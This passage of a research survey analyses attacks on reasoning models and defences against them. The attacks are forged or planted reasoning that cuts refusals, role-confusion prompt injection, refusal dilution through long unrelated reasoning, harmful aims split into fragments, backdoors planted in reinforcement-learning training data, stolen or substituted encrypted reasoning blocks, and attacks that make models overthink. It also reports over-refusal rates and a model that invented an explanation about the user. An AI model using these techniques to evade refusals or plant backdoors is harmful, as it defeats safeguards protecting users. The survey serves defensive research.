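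Yin and colleagues' ablation supports the same conclusion, since it restored refusals without retraining. It is weaker evidence on its own, because similar interventions make even base models refuse. These distilled models also started from base models, so their reasoning traces are not overriding a chat model's refusal training.

The early predictability of refusals doesn't show whether reasoning training weakened a model's refusals in its weights or left them intact but made the model more likely to start its trace in a way that leads to compliance. Either change could already be visible at the first token. With thinking turned off, Qwen3, OLMo and Phi refused some harmful requests that they answered with it on, so the trace did override a refusal in those cases. The comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations for requests the models answered in both modes.

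To decide between the two, researchers would need to run the same probe on a chat model before and after reasoning training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B are an obvious pair. Yong and Bach compared these models' activity at the end of the request, but they didn't test whether it predicts which requests s1.1-7B refuses.

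## Attacks that plant or dilute reasoning during use

In the R1 distillations, the first sentence of the reasoning trace often determined whether the model refused. An attacker who can influence a model's reasoning may therefore be able to influence its refusals, and a long trace gives the attacker more opportunities to do so than a chat model's direct answer.

Reasoning training teaches a model to act on the conclusions in its trace. If a model treats an outsider's text as its own reasoning, it may accept a claim it would question in a user's message. A long trace also puts thousands of tokens between a harmful request and the answer, which can weaken the internal signal that leads to refusal. A model that is good at combining information can also piece together a harmful aim from scattered hints, and may then help with it even though nobody asked outright.

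### Planted reasoning

In an early demonstration, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (*H-CoT*, 2025) wrote 50 requests for criminal methods, each presented as teaching material. OpenAI's o1 refused about 98 percent of them. When the researchers added planted reasoning to the requests, the refusal rate fell below 2 percent in some tests.

That fall occurred in OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-R1 initially refused only about 20 percent of the same requests, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking refused less than 10 percent, so their refusal rates had little room to fall.

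Kuo and colleagues think that o1 first checks whether its policy allows a response and then works out how to do the task. Planted text that reads like the second stage may lead the model to continue as if the request had already passed that check. They inferred this from the model's responses, since they had no access to its internal activity.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, later tried the same planted-reasoning attack on newer models, with different requests. It succeeded 60 to 66 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but only 11 percent against Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

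### How a model recognizes its own reasoning

A language model receives everything as one stream of text. Special markers divide the stream into roles: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its answers, and tool outputs such as web pages. Developers train models to trust each role to a different degree, which works only if the model correctly identifies which role each piece of text belongs to.

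In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models do this. They put the same passages of web text inside each kind of marker and fitted a linear probe to the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the differences caused by the markers. For each token, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as belonging to each role.

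Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85 percent on average as reasoning with the correct markers and 83 percent with all the markers removed. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text. The model's identification of its reasoning depended largely on style rather than on the markers.

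The same thing happened with forged reasoning in user messages that contained harmful requests. On average, the forged text scored 79.1 percent as the model's own reasoning and 3.2 percent as user text. The model's real reasoning scored only 67.7 percent as reasoning. When Ye and colleagues reworded the forgeries in ordinary prose without changing the argument, their reasoning score fell to 29.1 percent and their user-text score rose to 62.9 percent.

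Rewording also cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 10 percent across six OpenAI models. Forgeries that gave an absurd reason for complying worked about as well as those that gave a plausible one, so the models seem to have followed the conclusion regardless of the argument for it.

All six models complied with at most 4 percent of the harmful requests without the forged reasoning. Adding it raised the attack's success rate to more than 80 percent for o4-mini and the two GPT-OSS models, and to between 17 and 52 percent for the GPT-5 models. GPT-OSS's deliberative alignment training may make forged reasoning about policy more persuasive, because it taught the models to follow the conclusions of such reasoning. Testing this would require a comparison with similar models without that training.

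Ye and colleagues also sorted 626 attempts by the probe's score, which measures how strongly the model represented the forgery as its own reasoning. The attack succeeded 9 percent of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90 percent in the highest. But half of the attempts were the reworded versions, which had low scores and usually failed, so the trend may mostly reflect the difference between the two versions.

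A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages and varied only the text around it. An agent obeyed 2 percent of the time when its activity least resembled its response to user text and 70 percent when it most resembled it. This resemblance still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the role the surrounding text claimed. The result is still a correlation, and changing the role signal directly while holding the text fixed would be a stronger test of whether it causes the model to obey.

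### Current models and other cues

Two studies from late 2026 show that the problem persists and that style is only part of it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read a document containing planted text. The agents carried out a harmful task in up to 50 percent of runs when the text was written in the style of a model's own reasoning, but never when the same request was written in the style of a user's instructions.

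The 50 percent figure is for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. GLM-5.2, another open-weight Chinese model, was much less vulnerable, with a highest rate of 16 percent. The planted text came from the target model's own reasoning about the same task, so it contained the model's plan as well as its style. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge that either could have made the attack work.

Reasoning markers made a large difference to MiniMax-M2.5 even when the style was right, which is hard to explain if models go by style alone. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They asked models which role had produced a given passage and found that the models relied on both content and formatting. Fake formatting fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content almost never did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by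 content.

In ordinary conversations, the style, the formatting and the genuine markers all indicate the same speaker. A model can therefore do well in training by relying on any of them, without learning to use the genuine markers specifically, which are the only cue an attacker can't fake. This explains why even very capable models still make this mistake.

Edelman and colleagues studied text that impersonates a user, not forged reasoning. They compared how often an agent carried out a questionable task when the real user requested it and when the request came from tool output disguised as a user's message. The rates were nearly the same for Claude Opus 5 (28.6 and 29.7 percent), GPT-5.4 (49.8 and 47.8) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9 and 45.2). The test let the attacker insert any text, whereas some real tools filter what they pass on. But the results show that leading commercial models of 2026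 still misidentify who wrote the text they read, and forged reasoning exploits the same weakness.

Training against known attacks offers limited protection. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist fake formatting. Each version resisted new examples of the attack it was trained against. But training against fake formatting gave no protection against misleading content, and training against misleading content gave only slight protection against fake formatting.

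Ye and colleagues also point out that if a model learned to discount text that sounds like reasoning, without identifying its source, it would have to discount its own trace too. It would then benefit less from reasoning, and its trace would be a less reliable guide to what it does next.

### How long reasoning dilutes a refusal

Instead of forging reasoning, an attacker can make the model write a lot of harmless reasoning of its own. Zhao and colleagues combined harmful requests with long, unrelated reasoning tasks and got harmful answers to between 94 and 100 percent of the requests on four commercial models from 2025. They call the proposed mechanism refusal dilution.

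To study it, they computed a refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues had. They measured the strength of the refusal signal as

R = h · v

where h is the activity at the last token of the input and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. In Qwen3-14B, this direction had a strong effect on behavior. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11 to 91 percent, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94 to 1 percent.

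Zhao and colleagues then varied the amount of harmless reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. With more reasoning, R decreased for harmful requests, mostly in the model's later layers, and hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

One possible cause is simple arithmetic. A model divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, so each gets less as the text grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token request would get 4.8 percent of it after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.1 percent after 47,000. Real attention is far from even, so the researchers measured it:

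attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the harmless task

Both parts of the ratio refer to the original prompt, which stayed the same, so extra tokens alone would shrink both by the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. But the ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, so in addition to dilution, the model shifted its attention away from the harmful request and toward the task it was working on.

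The researchers also looked for the attention heads responsible by picking out those whose attention to the request declined most as the reasoning grew. Switching off six of them weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads did. These heads therefore support refusal, unlike the heads behind the refusal cliff, which suppress it. The experiment doesn't show that long reasoning weakens refusals through these heads. Testing that would require restoring their attention to the request during a long trace and checking whether the refusals came back.

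The evidence that length itself matters is mixed. In a pilot test, s1-32B, a reasoning model made from a Qwen chat model, complied with 27 percent of 100 harmful requests when its trace was cut to almost nothing, 51 percent with a normal trace and 80 percent with an extended one. GPT-5-mini showed no such trend: the full attack succeeded 72 percent of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76 percent at low effort and 68 percent at high effort. With only 50 requests, these differences amount to a few responses. The attack also disguises the harmful request, which could explain much of its success regardless of trace length.

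Contrary to the pilot result, Jiang and colleagues found that forcing the R1 distillations to think longer made them safer. The subject of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Thinking longer about a harmful request gives the model more chances to notice the harm, while thinking about something else draws attention away from it. This would reconcile their finding with the dilution experiments, but probably not with the pilot, where nothing suggests that the extra reasoning was about an unrelated task.

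### Harm that nobody stated

Refusal training mostly uses requests that state the harm openly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when they have to infer the harmful aim. For each of 100 harmful requests, they compared a version that stated the aim in full with versions that spread it over several incomplete fragments in a longer text.

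Across 15 models, an average of 95 to 100 percent of responses were safe when the text stated the harmful aim outright. The average fell to 55 percent when the model had to piece the aim together, and to 42 percent when it also had to find the pieces in the longest texts. A response counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it the top score for fulfilling the aim. Vague or failed answers counted as safe, so the models may have refused less often than these figures suggest.

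The models differed widely. In the longest texts, GPT-5.2 responded safely to fragmented aims 75 to 82 percent of the time, depending on how the fragments fitted together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 42 to 58 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 11 to 17 percent. These were leading models in late 2025, and their successors may do better.

A model had to combine the fragments to give an unsafe response, so the low safety scores already show that the models often could. Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless aims split up in the same way. GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed 95 to 100 percent of them, but in the longest texts only 40 to 53 percent of its responses to the harmful versions were safe. It could work out what the fragments added up to, but often didn't refuse when the result was harmful.

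Chat models have this weakness too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini gave safe responses only 13 to 43 percent of the time in the longest texts. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B, which responded safely to 12 percent of the fragmented aims in the longest texts at low reasoning effort and 63 percent at high effort. Traces from the smaller GPT-OSS model suggest that the extra reasoning helps the model recognize harm, which it failed to do in 73 percent of cases at low effort and 13 percent at high effort. The extra reasoning here was about the harmful material itself, which fits the idea that the subject of the reasoning matters more than its length.

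Fu and colleagues also tested two safety-tuned variants of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, one trained on the STAR-1 examples and the other with SafePATH, another safety training method for reasoning models. They measured over-refusal on XSTest. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe, aim stated | Safe, aim pieced together | Harmless questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
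| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0 | 34.2 | 1.6 |
| With SafePATH | 100.0 | 82.3 | 41.2 |
| With STAR-1 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 36.4 |

Both variants stopped giving unsafe responses on stated aims, so an ordinary safety test would have missed their remaining failures. On fragmented aims, SafePATH still gave unsafe responses 18 percent of the time and STAR-1 45 percent. The rise in over-refusal also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model that refuses two in five harmless questions will avoid some harmful answers without recognizing any more harm. Testing these variants on the harmless fragmented aims would show how much of the gain came from general caution.

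### Hiding the trace

Kuo and colleagues recommend that developers hide any reasoning about safety, because it shows attackers how the model decides. They noticed that OpenAI had begun to do this for some dangerous requests to o3-mini.

Hiding the trace may make forgeries less effective, but their own results show that it won't stop them. They used reasoning taken from o1 to attack o3-mini through an interface that didn't display its trace. The attack still had considerable success, though less than against o1. Illendula and colleagues found a similar pattern in MiniMax-M2.5, where text in GLM's reasoning style worked in 14 to 20 percent of runs, compared with 42 to 50 percent for text in MiniMax's own style. Hiding the trace is also not an option for open-weight models.

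Attackers may also be able to recover hidden reasoning. *EchoCoT* (2026) describes an attack that recovered hidden traces from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models with an average success rate of 46 percent. The rate fell to zero when the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning. The paper treats this loss of access as an ideal case, and a service that discards old reasoning might do worse on long tasks that build on it.

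### Marking where text came from

The software that runs a model always tracks whether a piece of text came from the user, a tool or the model itself, but it is difficult to get the model to use that information.

The simplest defense is to remove fake reasoning markers from incoming text. In tests by Illendula and colleagues, this cut the highest attack success rates against MiniMax-M2.5 from 42 and 50 percent to 8 and 10 percent. In a separate test, in which models had to protect customer records, it made no clear difference to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The researchers reasonably call the defense unreliable, but it takes little effort and clearly helps some models.

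Another approach builds the source into the model. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, label every token as coming from the developer, the model, the user or an untrusted source. When a model processes token i, it gives each earlier token j a score that determines how much attention j gets. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends on the two sources:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B(source of i, source of j)

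Here q_i and k_j are lists of numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and d is their length. B starts strongly negative when the model's own text or the user's text attends to untrusted text, and training adjusts it. Suppose two earlier tokens would otherwise get equal attention, and one is untrusted. If B is −5 for that token, its share drops from 50 percent to 0.7 percent, however convincing its style.

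Models with this change almost never obeyed planted instructions, and a judge rated their ordinary answers about as good as the original models'. Asking a model to respect written boundaries around untrusted text worked less well. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this cut the attack's success rate from 32.5 to 11.7 percent on one dataset, but only from 24.1 to 22.4 percent on another.

These results call for caution because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and didn't write reasoning traces. In the training examples, only the planted instruction was labeled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. A real application can't tell the two apart, so it would have to label the whole document untrusted, which might stop the model from reading it properly. The design also leaves attention to user text unrestricted, so it wouldn't block forged reasoning that a user types in.

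A less invasive option is to monitor the model for confusion about where text came from, without changing the model. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether the model represents each token as tool output, then compared the estimate with the true source. A mismatch suggests that the text is disguised as coming from another source. The probe separated successful attacks from clean text almost perfectly, although it was trained only on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks. It can't detect attacks that don't disguise their source, and because it checks only for disguised tool output, it would miss forged reasoning in a user's message.

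Results for probes of this kind depend heavily on their design. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the earlier probes of Ye and colleagues to detect injections in a Qwen and a Gemma model, and got AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82 in an exploratory test. Edelman and colleagues also found the earlier design weaker than theirs, which they attribute to the earlier probes being trained on single messages instead of whole conversations.

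### Checking the output

A separate check on the output doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. It looks well suited to defending against attacks that dilute the reasoning or leave the harm to be inferred, because a harmful answer is harmful regardless of how long the reasoning was or how the request was hidden. A checker that reads only the answer also isn't exposed to the text that misled the model.

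However, a check has to finish before the user sees anything. Kuo and colleagues saw DeepSeek's service display harmful answers and then replace them with a refusal, but a user could have copied the answers by then.

It also has to cover the trace wherever users can read it. When Illendula and colleagues tested whether planted reasoning could get models to reveal protected customer records, 20.8 percent of the leaks appeared only in the trace, where a filter on the final answer would have missed them. Sometimes the model identified the attack in its trace and still revealed the records there.

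An agent may already have taken a harmful action by the time its final answer is checked, and the answer may not mention that action. When the planted text imitated an agent's own reasoning and included fake markers, the agent did not mention the text in its final answer in 68 to 100 percent of runs, whether or not the attack had succeeded. Agents nearly always reported planted text written in the style of a user. Illendula and colleagues therefore recommend checking each tool call as it is made and limiting what the agent can reach. An unexpected network connection while an agent is summarizing a document is suspicious regardless of the agent's stated reasoning.

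## Poisoned training data, altered traces and wasted computation

An attacker who corrupts a model's training data changes its weights, so the damage lasts as long as the model is in use, whereas planted text affects a model only while the model is reading it. Attackers may also read or replace reasoning that a service saves after one turn and feeds back in the next. They can also make a model reason for much longer than a question needs, without changing its answers.

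### A trigger that the reward can't detect

A backdoor is a trained behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave chat models a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. They added 200 poisoned examples to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, without changing the program that calculates the reward.

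The attack works because that program checks only the final answer. In the poisoned examples, the model got no reward for refusing the harmful request, but full reward for a response that both helped with it and solved the problem. In Cho and colleagues' theory, this kind of unequal reward makes a model less safe.

GRPO then amplifies rare compliance. The model wrote eight responses to each problem. If one complies and answers correctly while the other seven refuse, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38. If all eight refuse, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the example, so the attack needs a model that complies occasionally.

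The table compares models after clean and poisoned training on mathematics. The safety score covers requests without the trigger, and higher is safer.

| Chat model | Harmful with trigger (%), clean | Harmful with trigger (%), poisoned | Safety score, clean | Safety score, poisoned | Benchmark accuracy, clean | Benchmark accuracy, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5 | 74.4 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
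| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6 | 67.1 | 33.5 | 33.2 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2 | 64.3 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7 | 73.2 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7 | 75.7 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Without the trigger, the clean and poisoned models are nearly indistinguishable. A developer's usual checks (reward during training, benchmarks and refusals of harmful requests) would all look normal. The same number of poisoned examples worked about as well in larger training sets, so adding clean data doesn't dilute the attack.

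The trigger is also a mild jailbreak without poisoned training. It raised the original 7B Qwen model's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench from 23.0 to 31.0 percent. After poisoned training, the rate with the trigger was 64.5 percent, so training accounts for most of the increase.

Backdoors installed through SFT are easier to notice than those installed through RLVR. With 200 poisoned examples, SFT lowered the 3B Qwen model's safety score by 8.1 points when the trigger was absent, while RLVR lowered it by 1.5. The RLVR backdoor also carried over better to harmful agent and coding tasks, succeeding 81.9 percent of the time versus 38.9 percent for SFT. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's other abilities less than SFT does, which is an advantage in ordinary training but here helps to hide the tampering.

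Longer reasoning didn't help a model ignore the trigger. After poisoned mathematics training, the attack succeeded 84.2 percent of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, with rates of 83.0 percent for traces under 500 tokens and 87.0 percent for those over 1,500. Guo, Shi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning amplifies the attack, but the four-point difference is weak evidence for that.

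The attack's triggers are long instructions, which are easier to detect than a single code word. The poisoned examples also contain harmful requests, which are out of place in a mathematics dataset, so screening the training prompts should catch many of them. Developers could also reward harmlessness across the whole response, as DeepSeek did in R1's last training stage.

### Encrypted reasoning that customers hold

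Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. But a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. To avoid storing that reasoning, the companies send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request.

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) reported in May, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, that these blocks could be reused outside their original conversation, but he didn't think the flaw was especially exciting. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in August, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, that it was serious, because a block from one customer's session also worked in another customer's, and usually with other models from the same company. Cheaper models had weaker safeguards against revealing reasoning, so an attacker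 could use them to expose what a stronger model had written.

The recovered text seems to have been close to the original. In tests on 120 programming problems per model, Panfilov and colleagues found that 82 to 89 percent of recovered traces were within 5 percent of the length the company had billed for. Similar lengths don't prove that the words match, and nobody outside the companies could compare the texts directly.

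The researchers then decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online. They recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Only 0.3 percent of the blocks contained private information, but 4.9 percent of the sessions had at least one such block. In real users' sessions, 64 of the recovered items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some secrets leaked because a user had asked the agent to remove them before publishing, and the agent listed them in its hidden reasoning. The users couldn't check the blocks because they couldn't read them.

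There is much less evidence about hazardous content. According to the paper's abstract, hidden reasoning revealed dangerous information even when the visible answer safely rejected a malicious request. The paper's only example is one in which Claude Opus 4.8 discussed weaknesses that make cars easy to steal, then gave manufacturers harmless advice on preventing theft. The answer was safe but not a refusal, and the prompt had asked the model to keep its thinking out of the answer. The general risk is still plausible, since R1's traces were also less safe than its answers. Developers also have a reason not to train harmful content out of traces, because doing so could teach models to conceal their thinking.

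Tampering was also possible, because the encryption stopped anyone from editing a block but not from replacing it with a whole block from another session. In one demonstration, a model with a substituted block was asked for a script to add a slide to a presentation, and the script it wrote also uploaded the file to an outside server. In another, an agent that resumed a shared research project uploaded its notes after every change. The planted instruction did not appear in the visible conversation.

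Substituting a block gave an attacker a stronger position than forging reasoning in a prompt, because the block contained text that a model had written, and the service presented it as the model's earlier reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues propose several fixes:

- The company could keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a reference number.
- It could tie each block to one user, conversation and model, and reject it anywhere else.
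- It could watch for blocks that reappear in unrelated sessions and cancel them.
- It could train its weaker models to refuse to reveal hidden reasoning.

The companies did not acknowledge any security implications when Green reported the flaw, but they acted on the second report. Panfilov and colleagues say the companies tightened their checks, for example so that a block works only with the model that produced it and in the same conversation. By August the attacks no longer worked.

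Tying encrypted reasoning blocks to a conversation makes it harder to switch models or shorten a long history, and it can't make the reasoning fully secret. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so someone may still get it to reveal that reasoning. The safest course for anyone publishing a session is to delete the blocks first.

### Making a model reason for too long

Reasoning models sometimes overthink without any attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes earlier work in which models given a question with a missing premise kept repeating their reasoning instead of saying that they couldn't answer. An attacker can also cause overthinking. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues planted harmless but laborious problems in material that a model consults, such as web pages. The model worked through the planted problem in its trace and then answered the user's question,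 usually as accurately as before.

The largest increase was in OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Its reasoning grew 46-fold, from about 160 to 7,440 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The multiple is so large partly because o1 normally uses very little reasoning on these questions. Its reasoning grew 13-fold on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, and 6- to 10-fold on three kinds of harder puzzle. The attack added a similar number of tokens each time, between 6,400 and 7,300.

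Wasted computation raises costs and makes services less available. Many services charge users a flat fee but pay for every token the model writes. At $270 per million output tokens, the price that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, 7,000 extra tokens would cost $1.89 per question. Users wait longer, and long requests can delay other people's. A model may also reach its output limit before it answers.

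A model that refused every dangerous request would be just as exposed to these attacks, because neither the user's question nor the planted problem is harmful. Three commercial and open-source filters, including Llama Guard, flagged none of the attacks. If the user's request were harmful, the attack could also weaken refusals, since Zhao and colleagues found that long, unrelated reasoning can do so, but *OverThink* didn't test this.

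Newer models are no more resistant. In later tests by Kumar and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The attack also affected coding agents. The largest increase was 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. All the agents still passed their software tests, so checking the finished work would not have revealed the attack.

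Defenses tend to reduce accuracy. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text removed most of the extra reasoning, but accuracy on the puzzles fell from 60 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. A more promising idea is to use only the user's question to set a limit on reasoning, before the model reads anything an attacker could have written.

### Whether models recover from corrupted reasoning

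Corrupted reasoning would matter less if models reliably detected errors in their own traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine models could solve. They interrupted each model's trace at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways and had the model continue each altered trace eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about another subject.

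In most cases, the models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Early changes did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. The models often wrote "Wait" just after the change and then returned to the problem. About 15 percent of the sentences in their traces normally expressed doubt, but this share jumped after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences.

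Doubt seems to help the models recover. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after an unrelated opening early in a logic problem, the share of problems on which the models recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points, but it rose by only about one point when they added it after a false fact.

Paraphrasing the trace so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it introduced no error. It removed many of the trace's expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, with only 7.6 percent of the following sentences expressing doubt. Paraphrasing early in the trace also shortened several models' traces by about 60 percent, so those models may have stopped before checking their work.

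Recovery also took extra computation. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by an average of more than 50 percent in every model, and by 665 percent in the smallest. Irrelevant text can therefore slow a model down even if nobody wrote it for that purpose.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that models almost never recovered from a different kind of corruption. Ou asked six open reasoning models for short poems on particular topics. While each model processed the request, Ou changed its internal activity to match a request for another topic but left the text unchanged. In the four models whose poems could be scored reliably, 99 percent of the poems were about the planted topic.

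Warnings in the prompt hardly helped. Even when a warning named the true topic, only 3 percent of the poems were about that topic alone. In 29 percent of the warned traces from the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the model made up an explanation involving the user. Asked for a poem about quarks, for example, it wrote that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics. In the other traces, it stated the planted topic without an explanation. The 29 percent figure is approximate because a human and an AI judge disagreed on 3 of the 24 traces that both labeled.

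The two findings are compatible because the studies corrupted different things. von Recum and colleagues left the question intact, so a model could compare a strange step with the problem it was solving. Ou changed the model's internal representation of the question, so a model that checked its work checked it against the planted topic. The 7B distillation's attention to the true topic was two to three times its usual level, but blocking that attention made no difference to the poem.

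A control experiment supports this explanation. Ou replaced the internal change with a written request for the other topic and kept the warning that named the original one. The same distilled model then followed the warning in six of eight cases, so it could correct a misleading request in its text but not the same content planted in its internal activity. The tasks may also have contributed, since a wrong step in mathematics soon leads to contradictions, while a poem about the wrong topic can still be coherent.

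Ou's method requires access to a model's internal activity, so an ordinary user of a commercial service couldn't use it. Someone who had broken into the servers could, and the saved conversation would show no sign of the attack.

Models may not recover from attacks through text, even though these attacks leave the user's request intact. The planted instruction to upload a presentation didn't contradict the request to add a slide, so comparing the two would not have exposed it. The same problem applies to refusals, which neither study tested. Rereading the question can help a model correct a mathematics answer, but a trace that has started to help with a harmful request matches what the user asked for, so rereading gives the model no sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

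## Training that restores refusals and what it costs

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that reasoning can make models safer. It says chat models fail at safety because they have to respond immediately, even to borderline requests, and because they have to infer the rules from large sets of labeled examples instead of being trained on the rules themselves.

In one example, a user sent OpenAI's o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution code and told it to answer without printing the decoded message. In its trace, o1 decoded the message, which asked what payment method to use for a pornographic website so that the police couldn't trace the user. It flagged the attempt to trick it, checked the request against OpenAI's policy on helping people break the law, and refused.

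### How deliberative alignment works

The training has four steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It gives this model prompts sorted by type of risk, each with the text of the relevant safety policy. The model writes traces that refer to the policy, followed by answers. A reward model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
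3. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The model now has to recall the policy, because the prompt no longer contains it.
4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model scoring new responses.

No human has to write a trace or an answer. Earlier methods also used written policies, but only to label or rate training examples, so the model never learned the text of the policies.

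In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 was better at avoiding harmful answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was also more permissive with harmless prompts. Those models are now long out of date. The comparison also can't show how much reasoning contributed, because o1 differed from the others in both reasoning and safety training. Testing o1 before and after steps 2 to 4 would have measured the effect of the safety training.

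Outsiders can test GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with this method. On the difficult prompts in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, it had the lowest unsafe rate of four reasoning models, at 26.5 percent, but also the highest over-refusal rate, at 44.9 percent. Thinking made it refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. This looks more like general caution than the better judgment OpenAI described in o1, though the models and prompts were different.

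### What the repairs train on

Researchers have tried several methods of restoring refusals in open models that require fewer resources. The methods differ mainly in what the model learns to write in its reasoning trace when it gets a harmful request.

The simplest repair is to train the model on short refusals. *Safety Tax* introduced DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs harmful questions with a fixed, short reasoning trace and a refusal, and used 1,000 of these examples.

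Other datasets copy safety reasoning from a stronger model. To make SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had the 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation respond to each five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random, leaving about 40,000 examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for STAR-1, a much smaller set of 1,000 policy-based examples selected from a larger one. Of these datasets, STAR-1 is the closest to deliberative alignment.

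Because of its filter, SafeChain's dataset contains few of the prompts on which the model most needed correcting. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability a, the prompt survives the filter with probability a⁵. A prompt that gets a safe response 95 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of surviving, while one that gets a safe response half the time has a 3 percent chance.

A third kind of repair trains only the start of the trace. In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained R1 distillations to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first". Training took 100 steps for the 7B Qwen model and 20 for the 8B Llama model, and less than five minutes for either. In one test, as few as eight harmful examples gave a substantial gain, which is consistent with the 50-example repair of s1.1-7B.

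The wording of the opening affects both safety and accuracy. When Jeung and colleagues trained the Llama model to begin by stating that the request was harmful, its unsafe rate on BeaverTails fell to 2.7 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for the SAFEPATH opening. But its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.4 to 47.6 percent, because it also used the new opening on mathematics problems and then stopped working on them. The SAFEPATH opening lets the model continue when it uses the opening on a harmless request, but MATH500 accuracy still fell to 84.0 percent, a larger loss than the paper's claim of preserved reasoning suggests.

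Inserting the same opening without any training also lowered the 7B model's average unsafe rate, from 45.3 to 18.5 percent, with almost no change in reasoning accuracy. An empty trace lowered the unsafe rate further, to 4.3 percent, but it reduced average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65.3 to 47.3 percent, which makes it a poor permanent fix for a model that people use for its reasoning.

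### Training a model on its own refusals

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own safety examples. They added an instruction to each harmful prompt saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. The model wrote a trace and a refusal, and Llama Guard 3 discarded unsafe responses. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on the remaining responses, along with its ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

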